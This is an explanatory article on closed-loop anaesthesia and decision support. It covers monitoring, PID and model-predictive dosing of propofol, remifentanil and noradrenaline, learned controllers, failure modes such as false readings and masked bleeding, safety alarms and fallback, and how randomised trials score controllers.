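# Closed-loop anaesthesia and intraoperative decision support: safety gains, situation awareness and manual skill

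## What the anaesthesiologist does during surgery, and what machines can take over

General anaesthesia is a reversible state in which drugs keep a patient unconscious, still, free of pain and unable to form memories. The anaesthesiologist is the physician who produces that state, keeps the patient safe while it lasts and ends it. In closed-loop anaesthesia, a computer does part of this work. It takes a measurement from the patient, such as brain activity, compares it with a target and changes the dose of a drug without waiting for anyone. In intraoperative decision support, software predicts, warns or recommends, and a person decides and acts.

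No single drug produces all the effects of anaesthesia well, so anaesthesiologists usually combine several, a practice they call balanced anaesthesia. *Perioperative Multimodal General Anesthesia Focusing on Specific CNS Targets* describes the usual combination: an opioid to counter pain signals, propofol into a vein to bring on unconsciousness, an inhaled vapour to sustain it, and a muscle relaxant to keep the patient still. Smaller doses of several drugs avoid the side effects that a large dose of one would cause.

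### One operation from start to finish

Suppose an older adult who weighs 70 kg is about to have keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. The anaesthesiologist attaches the monitors before giving any drugs. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* summarises the minimum set by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). The standards require monitoring of oxygenation, ventilation and circulation in every case, and of temperature where it is likely to change. They also require blood pressure and heart rate checks at least every five minutes and a qualified anaesthesia professional in the room throughout. They do not require monitoring of brain activity or muscle relaxation, the two signals that closed-loop drug systems mostly use.

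The next step is induction, the passage into unconsciousness. One ordinary regimen, from *Preoperative Cognitive Impairment and the Prevalence of Postoperative Delirium*, is 1–2 micrograms of fentanyl (an opioid), 1–2 mg of propofol and 0.6 mg of rocuronium (a muscle relaxant) per kilogram of body weight. For this patient that is 70–140 micrograms, 70–140 mg and 42 mg. Propofol acts within about a minute, and an induction dose can depress breathing profoundly. Rocuronium reaches its full effect in one to three minutes and then lasts more than forty, according to the online medical reference StatPearls (2025). So for a few minutes the patient can neither breathe nor protect the airway, and blood pressure often falls at the same time. A closed-loop drug system does none of the manual work this requires. The anaesthesiologist has to push oxygen in through a mask, pass a tube into the windpipe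 and confirm from the carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas that the tube is in the right place.

Maintenance is the long middle stretch of an anaesthetic, when the ventilator breathes for the patient and either a vapour such as sevoflurane or a continuous infusion of propofol keeps the patient unconscious. The drug doses and ventilation the patient needs keep changing. When the surgeon cuts, the nervous system still responds to the injury, and heart rate and blood pressure climb unless the patient has been given enough opioid. When the surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, the blood absorbs some of the gas and the anaesthesiologist turns up the ventilator to clear it. Half an hour after the incision, little may be happening in the wound, and the dose that was right for the incision is then too large.

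Near the end the anaesthesiologist stops the anaesthetic, checks that muscle strength has returned, often gives a drug that reverses the relaxant, and takes out the tube once the patient is breathing well. This last phase is emergence. Across all three phases the anaesthesiologist is managing roughly six things:

| Variable | What the anaesthesiologist watches | What the anaesthesiologist changes |
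|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis (unconsciousness) | Vapour concentration in exhaled gas, or predicted propofol concentration; sometimes a processed EEG | Propofol or vapour |
| Response to pain | Heart rate, blood pressure, movement | Opioid dose |
| Muscle relaxation | Twitch response to nerve stimulation | Relaxant, later a reversal drug |
| Blood pressure | Arm cuff, or a cannula in an artery | Vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), fluids, anaesthetic dose |
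| Fluids | Blood loss, urine output, shape of the arterial pressure wave | Fluid infusions, blood |
| Ventilation | Exhaled carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation, airway pressure | Breathing rate, breath volume, oxygen fraction |

The rows are interdependent, and much of the anaesthesiologist's skill lies in managing them together. Propofol lowers blood pressure as well as consciousness. Low pressure may mean too much propofol, too little fluid or a bleeding vessel, and each needs a different treatment. Because of these interactions, Cole, Cannesson and Warner (2025), in *The Future of Anesthesia*, would like a single master controller instead of separate automatic systems for hypnosis, fluids and circulation.

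### BIS, train-of-four, MAP and TCI

No clinical sign reliably shows how deeply unconscious a patient is, as *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation* points out. In routine practice, anaesthesiologists therefore go by drug concentrations, which are measured for vapours and predicted for intravenous drugs. The bispectral index (BIS) is meant to be a more direct measure. Electrodes on the forehead pick up the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity, and proprietary software converts it into a number from 0 (a flat trace) to 100 (fully awake). The usual target in surgery is 40 to 60. A patient above that range may be too lightly anaesthetised, while one below it is probably getting more drug than the operation requires.

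The response to pain has no comparably established measure. Companies sell monitors that estimate it from signals such as heart rate variability, but *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* notes that earlier systems that automated both propofol and remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, used the EEG to set both doses. The opioid dose in those systems therefore depended on a brain signal that reflects pain only indirectly.

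Muscle relaxation is easier. In the train-of-four test, a stimulator sends four small electrical pulses, half a second apart, to a nerve, usually at the wrist, and each pulse makes the thumb twitch. Without a relaxant, the four twitches are equal. As a relaxant such as rocuronium takes effect, the later twitches weaken, then the twitches disappear one by one, starting with the fourth. The anaesthesiologist counts the twitches during surgery. At the end, a device measures the ratio of the fourth twitch to the first, and a ratio of at least 0.9 is the usual standard for safely removing the breathing tube.

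Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average arterial pressure over a heartbeat. The heart spends longer relaxing than contracting, so a common approximation adds a third of the gap between the two blood pressure readings to the lower (diastolic) one. A pressure of 120/80 gives a MAP of about 93 mmHg, and 85/55 gives 65 mmHg. Researchers often define intraoperative hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg. A cuff that inflates every five minutes can miss nearly five minutes of low pressure, while a cannula in an artery shows the pressure at every beat.

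In target-controlled infusion (TCI), the clinician enters the patient's details and a desired drug concentration, and the pump uses a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body to compute the infusion rate that should reach it. The pump starts fast, then slows as muscle and fat take up the drug. It measures neither the concentration nor the effect, so TCI is not a closed loop, though people easily mistake it for one. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* acknowledges that all the models are imperfect and that drug distribution can change within one patient over a short time. If BIS drifts upwards, somebody has to notice and raise the target.

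### A ladder of automation

Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, separate three kinds of equipment. The user powers a tool directly; a machine adds outside power but stays under direct control; automation begins when a machine changes what it is doing without direct input, in pursuit of an objective that the user has set. For the operating room a finer scale helps. Writers on surgical robots, among them *The robotic PIANO*, sort automated functions into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Adapted to anaesthesia, that gives a ladder of five rungs:

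1. **Display.** The machine presents information and does nothing else. Visual Patient, which *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* examines, turns the vital signs into an animated figure of the patient.
2. **Alarm.** The machine makes a noise when a value crosses a limit, like the alarm for a disconnected breathing circuit that the ASA standards require during mechanical ventilation.
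3. **Prediction.** The software estimates what is about to happen; the Hypotension Prediction Index, for example, warns of coming low blood pressure.
4. **Recommendation.** The software proposes a treatment. Assisted Fluid Management, originally from Edwards Lifesciences, suggests when to give a dose of fluid, and the anaesthesiologist accepts or declines.
5. **Automatic action under supervision.** The machine changes the dose itself. The system in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* gives all three drugs on the basis of BIS and train-of-four data.

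Decision support covers the middle levels of automation, and closed-loop systems the top level. Seger and Cannesson compare a closed loop to cruise control, which measures the car's speed and adjusts engine power to hold the speed the driver chose. At the lower levels, in their terms, the loop stays open until a person closes it. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* instead describes an anaesthesiologist with a depth monitor as already forming a closed loop, in which the person is both the controller and the one who gives the drug. On either description, the top level moves the person from acting within the loop to supervising it. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, a paper on controller design, still requires that an anaesthetist supervise the use of such algorithms.

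A target-controlled infusion (TCI) pump adjusts its own rate for hours to reach and maintain a target drug concentration, so it meets Seger and Cannesson's definition of automation. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) also counts TCI as one of the two families of automated anaesthesia. But TCI isn't closed-loop, because the pump calculates its rate from the patient's weight and a model of how the drug moves through the body, without measuring the drug's concentration or effect.

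Even the most automated systems leave much of the work to the anaesthesiologist. Current systems concentrate on the operation itself, and the anaesthesiologist switches modes by hand around induction and emergence, according to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*. A system that responds to BIS can raise the dose only after BIS has changed, whereas an anaesthesiologist who sees the surgeon reach for the scalpel can give the opioid before the incision. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* treats this as a basic limitation of closed loops. Anticipation is still mostly left to the anaesthesiologist, but the limitation may be temporary, since the draping study tries to predict the start of surgery from video of staff covering the patient with sterile drapes.

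Systems higher on the ladder don't necessarily use more sophisticated software. Most closed-loop systems use classical control rules, above all the PID controller, a long-established tool in the process industries that computes a dose from the gap between the measured value and the target. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, is more common a rung or two lower, in prediction tools such as the Hypotension Prediction Index. Machine-learning controllers are mainly found in research. Of the five machine-learning studies tabulated in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, four ran in simulation, and the one with clinical data predicted BIS. An earlier review of automatic fluid systems, *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, found none that used deep learning. "AI-driven anaesthesia" can therefore mean a learned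 model that only issues a warning, or a fairly simple formula that controls a pump. The risks differ because a person must act on a bad prediction before it affects the patient, whereas a closed loop will deliver a bad dose unless someone intervenes.

### Situation awareness and the dispute over automation

Whether a person intervenes in time depends on what they have noticed and understood. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose work began in aviation, called this situation awareness and divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applies this scheme to anaesthesia, where perception includes the monitors as well as the patient, the surgical field and the conversation in the room.

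*Three Quarters of Preventable Patient Harm Stems from Situation Awareness Breakdowns* (Tscholl, Hunn and Gasciauskaite, 2024) uses the case of a bleeding patient to show how the levels of situation awareness build on one another. At the first level, the anaesthesiologist notices that the blood pressure is gradually falling, the suction canisters are filling and the surgeon is becoming nervous. At the second, the anaesthesiologist concludes from these signs that the patient is bleeding. At the third, the anaesthesiologist predicts how the situation will develop, judges that they may need help and phones for it. Because each level depends on the one below, an anaesthesiologist who is busy with the ventilator settings and misses the falling pressure cannot work out what it means.

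The dispute is over how automation affects this chain. Cole and colleagues make the optimistic case that a closed loop should keep the patient in the right range for more of the time, which in theory means fewer complications. It should also relieve the clinician of repetitive adjustments, leaving more time for situation awareness and the patient as a whole. (Cannesson consults for monitoring companies and co-owns two firms, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.) The draping study adds that anaesthesiologists constantly switch between tasks, which may itself lead to errors.

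The opposing case comes largely from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. An anaesthesiologist who has not adjusted the propofol for two hours has less reason to check it, and may have only a vague idea of why the dose is what it is. Over a career, they also get less practice at dosing by hand. Researchers call the first problem complacency and the second deskilling. Both matter because safety still depends on the anaesthesiologist taking over when the automatic system can't handle a case, and those cases are unlikely to be easy.

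Bleeding during closed-loop blood pressure control could support the case for or against automation. If a closed loop is holding MAP at 75 mmHg by adjusting a vasopressor and the patient starts to bleed, the pressure hardly moves for a while because the pump delivers more and more drug. The first cue is then a rising infusion rate instead of a falling pressure. An anaesthesiologist watching the pump sees the warning while the patient is still stable and has both hands free to respond, but one watching only the pressure finds out late, when the patient has less reserve.

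Much therefore depends on how the freed attention is used, which is not entirely up to the anaesthesiologist. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists among the benefits of closed loops that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations at once from a control room. A hospital that did this would use the freed attention for other patients, and the argument that automation leaves more attention for each patient would no longer apply. The arrangement would also conflict with the ASA rule that a qualified professional stays in the room.

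## How a closed-loop system doses, and where its design can fail

Whether one person could safely watch several automated anaesthetics from a control room depends on how closed loops fail, and most failures follow from how the loops work. A loop repeats the same short cycle throughout the operation. A sensor takes a reading, the system smooths it and compares it with the target, and the controller adjusts the pump. There is then a delay before the drug acts and the sensor detects the result.

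The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these controllers, IEC 60601-1-10 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2020), includes a diagram of the control loop with the patient as one of several components. The diagram shows disturbances acting on the patient, though according to a note they can act on any other part of the loop too. In an operation, a disturbance could be an incision or a bleeding vessel. The standard covers only controllers that receive feedback from a patient, so it excludes TCI pumps.

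### From a BIS reading to a pump rate

A closed-loop system might give propofol to hold BIS at 50. The monitor updates BIS every second, but much of the second-to-second change is noise, and dosing on it would make the pump change rate erratically. Users can therefore set the monitor to average over 15 or 30 seconds, and the controller in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* changes its doses only every 30 seconds. But averaging adds a delay, so if BIS climbs steadily, a 30-second average lags it by about 15 seconds.

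Next the software subtracts the target from the measurement. A BIS of 62 against a target of 50 gives an error of +12. (Engineers usually subtract in the opposite order, as the IEC diagram does. With propofol this way round is easier to follow, because a positive error then means more drug.) Most loops convert the error into a dose with the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

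Here *u* is the infusion rate, *u*₀ is the rate at which the patient was last steady, and *e* is the error. The three *K*s are gains, constants that the designer chooses.

The proportional term responds to the current error. It shrinks as BIS approaches 50, so on its own it would leave a patient who now needs more than *u*₀ somewhere above the target. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps raising the rate for as long as BIS stays above the target. The derivative term opposes changes in BIS by raising the rate while BIS is climbing and lowering it once BIS starts to fall.

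In this example, a 70 kg patient has been steady at BIS 50 on 6.0 mg/kg/h of propofol. The surgeon starts pulling on tissue, and BIS climbs 3 points a minute for four minutes, reaching 62. The controller's gains are invented for illustration: *K*p is 0.10, *K*i is 0.02 and *K*d is 0.10, with BIS in points and time in minutes.

| Term | Calculation | Added rate (mg/kg/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.10 × 12 points | 1.20 |
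| Integral | 0.02 × 24 point-minutes (an average error of 6 over 4 minutes) | 0.48 |
| Derivative | 0.10 × 3 points per minute | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.98 |

The new rate is 7.98 mg/kg/h. With propofol at 10 mg/ml, the pump goes from 42 to about 56 ml an hour. Suppose BIS is back at 58 a minute later. The proportional term drops to 0.80 and the derivative term turns negative, at −0.40, but the integral term has grown to 0.68 because BIS was above the target for the whole minute. The rate falls to 7.08 mg/kg/h.

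Before a rate reaches the pump, the software checks it against limits. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), a review by Japan's device regulator of a closed-loop system for propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium, describes software that keeps every dose within the drug's approved labelling. The Japanese label for propofol gives a maintenance rate of 4 to 10 mg/kg/h. The remifentanil label also limits how quickly the rate can change. It allows increases of 25 to 100% or decreases of 25 to 50%, at intervals of two to five minutes, and the rate may never exceed 2.0 micrograms/kg/min.

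A cap on the infusion rate creates a problem called integral windup. If the pump is at 10 mg/kg/h and BIS is still 62, the integral term in the example keeps growing by 0.24 mg/kg/h every minute, although the pump cannot go any faster. When BIS finally falls, this excess delays the dose reduction. The usual fix is to stop updating the integral term while the pump is at its limit.

### Why loops overshoot

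The pump puts propofol into a vein, but propofol acts in the brain. Pharmacologists handle the gap with the effect-site concentration, the concentration in an imaginary compartment that stands for the brain and fills from the blood:

$$\frac{dC_e}{dt} = k_{e0}\,(C_p - C_e)$$

*C*p is the drug concentration in the blood, *C*e is the concentration at the effect site, and *k*e0 sets how fast *C*e follows *C*p. With an illustrative *k*e0 of 0.3 per minute, *C*e closes 26% of the gap created by a sudden rise in *C*p after one minute, 45% after two and 78% after five. Software normally computes both concentrations from a model of a typical patient. Researchers have tried to reduce the resulting error. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* describes an algorithm that used blood samples from the first hour of anaesthesia to fit the model to the individual.

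This delay makes a loop overshoot. While propofol is still on its way to the brain, BIS stays high, so the controller keeps adding more. By the time BIS reaches 50, the concentration in the blood is higher than in the brain, so the concentration in the brain keeps rising and BIS falls below the target. The controller then cuts the infusion rate, but the pump cannot remove drug, so the patient stays too deeply anaesthetised until the body has redistributed and cleared the excess. If the gains are high enough, BIS swings up and down around the target.

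How far BIS sinks depends on the patient's dose-response curve. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (2026) uses a Hill function, an S-shaped curve common in pharmacology, which simplifies to:

$$BIS = \frac{E_0}{1 + U^{\gamma}}, \qquad U = \frac{C_e^{prop}}{C_{50}^{prop}} + \frac{C_e^{remi}}{C_{50}^{remi}}$$

*E*₀ is the patient's BIS when awake, each *C*₅₀ is the concentration at which that drug alone would halve this value, and γ sets the steepness of the curve. With an *E*₀ of 100 and a γ of 2, a BIS of 62 corresponds to a *U* of 0.78, a BIS of 50 to 1.00 and a BIS of 40 to 1.22. So about a fifth too much drug effect lowers this patient's BIS from the target of 50 to 40, the bottom of the usual range. Curves differ between patients, so controller gains that suit this patient may make the system respond too slowly or too strongly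 in another.

Some designers replace the PID rule with model predictive control. At each step the controller forecasts BIS under many possible infusion schedules, picks the best one within the dose limits, carries out only the first step of that schedule and then forecasts again. The forecast accounts for drug that has been infused but has not yet taken effect, so the controller can slow the infusion before BIS reaches the target. However, the forecast depends on a model that may describe the patient badly.

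### Four kinds of loop

| Loop | What it measures | What it adjusts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS–propofol | Processed EEG | Propofol | The effect lags the dose by minutes |
| Propofol–remifentanil | The same EEG number | Both drugs | One number has to set two doses |
| MAP–noradrenaline | Arterial pressure | Noradrenaline, a vasopressor | Pressure can be normal while blood flow is low |
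| Fluid | Blood pumped per heartbeat, before and after a test dose | Fluid | The answer takes minutes, and the fluid stays in |

In the Hill formula, BIS depends only on the sum *U*, so 0.8 from propofol and 0.2 from remifentanil give the same reading as 0.6 and 0.4. The first patient may react strongly to the incision, and the second may be slow to start breathing. A dual-drug controller that measures only BIS therefore needs another rule to choose between these combinations.

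Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, compare three ways of setting the remifentanil rate. The earlier Dual-Loop system sets it by fixed rules, while iControl-RP lets the anaesthesiologist choose a baseline remifentanil infusion. Their own system, ACTIVA, ties remifentanil to propofol in a ratio that the anaesthesiologist can change, though it stayed at 2 micrograms of remifentanil per milligram of propofol throughout the study. *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (2025) argues that such ratios limit flexibility and proposes a predictive controller that sets the two drugs without one. The Japanese system that PMDA reviewed keeps updating a curve of the propofol and remifentanil combinations that should give the patient a BIS of 45, and selects a point on that curve.

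Schiavo and colleagues gave ACTIVA to 139 patients having plastic surgery and judged that it compared favourably with Dual-Loop and iControl-RP. In their table, however, ACTIVA kept the depth reading between 40 and 60 for 79% of maintenance, against 85% for Dual-Loop and 88% for iControl-RP. Induction was much faster with ACTIVA, taking under two minutes instead of more than four. These comparisons are limited because the figures for the other two systems came from older trials in other patients, and iControl-RP used a different EEG index. In all three systems, the median error during maintenance was on the deep side of the target, by 10%, 6% and 3%. A pump that can add drug but not remove it would produce this bias, although the study did not investigate the cause.

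Noradrenaline is an easier drug to control in a MAP–noradrenaline loop because it acts within about a minute and wears off within a few more, so an overshoot is brief. However, the loop needs beat-by-beat pressure readings from an arterial cannula.

Fluid needs a different kind of rule, because extra fluid raises the heart's output only if the heart is underfilled, and a single pressure reading is a poor guide to whether it is. A fluid loop can give a test bolus, for example 100 ml over a few minutes, and compare the volume of blood per heartbeat before and after. If the volume rises by more than perhaps 10%, the loop gives another bolus, and otherwise it stops and waits.

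### Controllers that learn from data

An engineer can inspect the three numbers in a PID controller. Reinforcement learning software instead tries doses, receives a score for each result and gradually selects high-scoring doses more often. Nobody trains such a controller on patients, because training involves giving random doses. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, the controller picks doses at random 80% of the time at the start of each simulated case.

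Li and colleagues, who wrote that paper, used recordings of 550 general and 459 thoracic operations. From these they built a simulator, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions the software averages) that predicts the patient's state 30 seconds ahead. One learning agent controls propofol and a second controls remifentanil. They share a score:

$$\text{Reward} = \exp\left(-\frac{(BIS-50)^2}{2\cdot 20^2}\right)$$

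A BIS of 50 scores 1.00. BIS values of 62 and 38 both score 0.84, although a patient at 62 is drifting towards waking and one at 38 is getting too much drug. The simulator includes blood pressure but the score does not, so a policy that reached BIS 50 at a MAP of 55 would still score 1.00. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* reports better dosing than the anaesthesiologists in the recordings achieved. But the anaesthesiologists were treating real patients, while the policy was tested in a simulator trained only on doses that anaesthesiologists had chosen. The simulator's forecasts are weakest for unusual doses, which a new policy is likely to use.

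Other recent studies also did not dose patients. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train a controller to choose hourly doses of propofol, opioids and two other kinds of sedative, with the goal of reducing pain and deaths. The controller made its recommendations on past cases, and intensive care moves more slowly than surgery. MIT News reported in 2022 on a learned propofol controller that outperformed more traditional software in simulated patients and chose doses close to those of real anaesthesiologists. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not show what would have happened if the software's doses had been given when they differed from the anaesthesiologists' choices.

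People have received anaesthetics from a learned controller, though. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, tested one in human volunteers. CenterWatch's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025) describes a trial of 164 fairly healthy adults having procedures of under an hour at five Chinese hospitals. One of its sponsors, Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, employs several of Li's co-authors. The entry, dated May 2025, lists the trial as still recruiting and gives no results. Veeva lists a trial of decision support, in which a learned system displays propofol and remifentanil doses and the anaesthesiologist makes every decision. Success in that trial would not show that the software can safely run the pump.

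Regulators have not settled how to judge these controllers. The IEC standard covers neural networks along with older designs. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss their test plans with it first.

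### When the reading is wrong

Any controller acts on the displayed number. BIS is easily disturbed because the EEG signal is only a few millionths of a volt. Tension in the forehead muscles adds fast electrical activity that can push BIS up in an unconscious patient, and a muscle relaxant removes this activity. Electrocautery, the electric current surgeons use to cut tissue and seal vessels, can obscure the signal completely. The anaesthetic ketamine is a harder case because it tends to increase fast EEG activity, so BIS can rise after a dose that has deepened anaesthesia.

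In each of these cases an anaesthesiologist might look at the patient, remember the ketamine and ignore the BIS reading, but a BIS loop gives more propofol. If the disturbance lasts, the integral term keeps adjusting the dose until the display shows 50. If BIS reads 12 points too high, the loop therefore settles at a true value of 38. If it reads 12 points too low, the true value is 62 and the patient may be close to waking.

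The same thing can happen with blood pressure. The sensor for an arterial line often hangs on a pole at the height of the patient's heart. If someone raises the operating table by 20 cm and forgets to raise the sensor, the column of fluid in the tubing adds about 15 mmHg to the reading. A loop with a target MAP of 75 mmHg then reduces the noradrenaline until the true MAP is 60, below the usual limit for hypotension, while the monitor shows a steady 75.

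These stable errors are worse than noisy ones because a BIS that jumps wildly makes people suspicious. The usual performance figures don't reveal them either. Time in the BIS range is calculated from the same sensor that controls the pump, so a case with a constant 12-point error could score 100%.

Faults at the pumps are less subtle. PMDA records that in the Japanese licensing trial, staff found that one patient's remifentanil and rocuronium pumps had been set up in reverse order before intubation. Such an error can send each dose command to the wrong syringe even when the controller has computed both doses correctly.

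### Loops that work against each other

Propofol lowers blood pressure, so a propofol loop and a noradrenaline loop in the same patient are connected even if their designers didn't intend it. Suppose muscle activity raises BIS. The first loop adds propofol, the vessels relax and MAP drops. The second loop then adds noradrenaline. Both readings return to target, but the patient is now receiving too much of both drugs, and the main display doesn't show it.

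Two controllers that respond to the same signal can also overcorrect. If a propofol controller and a remifentanil controller each try to correct the whole error when BIS is 62, the patient gets two corrections for one error and BIS overshoots. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier system with separate PID controllers for propofol, remifentanil and ventilation, saying that nobody could tell how much each controller was contributing and that the system could end up relying too heavily on one drug.

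The remedy is to coordinate the loops, which developers have begun to do. *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), from Japan's medical research funding agency, AMED, describes a University of Fukui project that built one loop for fluid and another for drugs that act on the circulation, tried each in patients, and then merged them into a single system. A merged controller can treat low blood pressure as one problem with several possible treatments, but it still has to select the right one.

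### Bleeding behind a steady pressure

That choice becomes urgent when a patient bleeds. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels. A 70 kg patient with an output of 5 litres a minute therefore needs a resistance of 15 units for a MAP of 75 mmHg. If bleeding reduces the output to 4 litres, a noradrenaline loop with that target and no automatic fluid can maintain it only by raising resistance to 18.75 units, a quarter more.

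The table shows invented figures for the patient over 40 minutes to illustrate the mechanism. In this example, the body does not compensate by itself, nobody intervenes, and the loop has a dose cap of 0.20 micrograms/kg/min.

| Minute | Blood lost (ml) | Heart's output (l/min) | MAP if noradrenaline stays at 0.04 | MAP with the loop | Noradrenaline from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 75 | 75 | 0.04 |
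| 10 | 300 | 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 700 | 4.0 | 60 | 75 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 3.3 | 50 | 75 | 0.20 (cap) |
| 35 | 1,450 | 2.9 | 44 | 66 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1,700 | 2.5 | 38 | 57 | 0.20 |

Without the loop, a pressure alarm set at 65 sounds after about 13 minutes, when the patient has lost about 430 ml of blood. With the loop, it sounds just after minute 35, when the patient has lost a litre more. By then the pump is at its limit and the pressure is falling fast.

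The loop has helped in the meantime by keeping MAP at 75 rather than 50, which maintains more blood flow to the brain and heart. The patient might have come to harm sooner without the loop. But noradrenaline does not replace the lost blood, and cardiac output falls in the same way in both columns.

An alarm on a doubled noradrenaline dose would sound at about minute 15, within a couple of minutes of the pressure alarm in the patient without a loop. The dose alarm would be less specific, because noradrenaline also rises when the propofol dose is increased or an epidural takes effect. An anaesthesiologist who adjusts noradrenaline by hand also masks the falling pressure, but has raised the dose three times, with a chance each time to wonder why it was needed.

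Adding a fluid loop helps the patient but makes the bleeding even harder to detect. Each test bolus improves the heart's output, so the loop gives another, and both pressure and flow can stay close to normal. But clear fluid carries hardly any oxygen, and haemoglobin falls with every bolus. The total volume given is therefore a second warning sign, alongside the noradrenaline rate.

### Checks, alarms and fallback

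The simplest defence is to check the signal before acting on it. BIS monitors calculate a signal quality score, and one outcome measure in the Japanese trial excluded BIS readings with a score below 80, since noise from electrocautery and similar sources makes them less reliable. A controller can apply the same rule and stop responding to BIS until the score recovers. This works for electrocautery but does much less for ketamine, where the EEG is clean but the BIS value is misleading, or for a pressure sensor at the wrong height. In those cases, the reading needs to be compared with something independent, such as the predicted propofol concentration or a cuff on the other arm.

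Dose caps limit the damage a false reading can do, but they are hard to set. In the bleeding patient, a lower cap would have exposed the haemorrhage earlier but also withdrawn support earlier.

An alarm on controller effort avoids that trade-off because it sounds while the pump can still respond. It can use the dose, how fast the dose is rising or how long the pump has been at its limit. The IEC standard has clauses on alarms, recording the loop's variables and managing disturbances. The alarms that PMDA describes for the Japanese system go off when BIS or the twitch count passes a set limit or when communication fails. Most of the other safety functions are blacked out in the published report.

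When the software detects a fault, it should move to a state chosen in advance. The FDA calls this fallback mode, according to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, and the definition covers only faults the device has detected. A steady BIS reading of 50 when the true value is 38 would not trigger it. The right state also depends on the drug. Stopping propofol risks waking the patient during the operation, and stopping noradrenaline can lower blood pressure within minutes. Holding the last rate is safer than stopping for both drugs, unless a false reading had already raised that rate. In that case, the average rate over the preceding ten minutes may be a better choice. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* gives a learned policy a similar option to abstain and leave the dose to the clinician, although so far only on past records.

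The last part of the design is the transfer between automatic and manual control. If the manual setting is an hour old, switching to it can make the dose jump, so engineers start manual mode at the last automatic rate. When automatic control resumes, the software adjusts the integral term to keep the dose steady. If the anaesthesiologist has set propofol to 7.0 mg/kg/h and the proportional term contributes 0.5, the software sets the rest to 6.5 and the pump continues at 7.0. A smooth transfer also preserves any error in the dose. For the bleeding patient, 0.20 micrograms/kg/min of noradrenaline is the right rate to continue for the next few minutes, but a propofol rate that has risen because of muscle activity needs to be cut at once. The anaesthesiologist needs a record of how the system reached each rate to tell these cases apart.

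## Randomised trials of automated drug and fluid delivery

Engineering analysis can show how a closed loop might hide a bleed or respond to a false reading, but not how often that happens or whether an anaesthesiologist dosing by hand would do better. To find out, researchers randomly assign patients to closed-loop or manual dosing and compare the two groups. Most of these trials measure how close a reading such as BIS stays to its target, because even a small trial can detect a difference in that.

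### Scoring a controller

The basic measure is the performance error, the gap between a reading and the target as a percentage of the target:

$$PE = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{target}}{\text{target}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the target is a BIS of 50 and the monitor gives five readings.

| BIS reading | Performance error | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −10% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | −20% | 20% |
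| 60 | +20% | 20% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

The median of the signed errors is 0, so this patient was neither too deep nor too light on the whole. The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) ignores the sign. Put in order, the sizes are 0, 0, 10, 20 and 20, so the MDAPE is 10%. Wobble is the median distance between each error and the patient's own median error. That median is 0 here, so wobble is also 10%. The global score combines these with the fraction of time that BIS spends between 40 and 60:

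$$\text{Global score} = \frac{\text{MDAPE} + \text{wobble}}{\text{fraction of time in range}}$$

A lower global score is better. If readings of 40 and 60 count as in range, this patient scores (10 + 10) / 1 = 20. If they don't, only three of the five readings are in range and the score is 33. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, used the global score as the primary outcome in a trial of 180 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Closed-loop control scored better than open-loop control.

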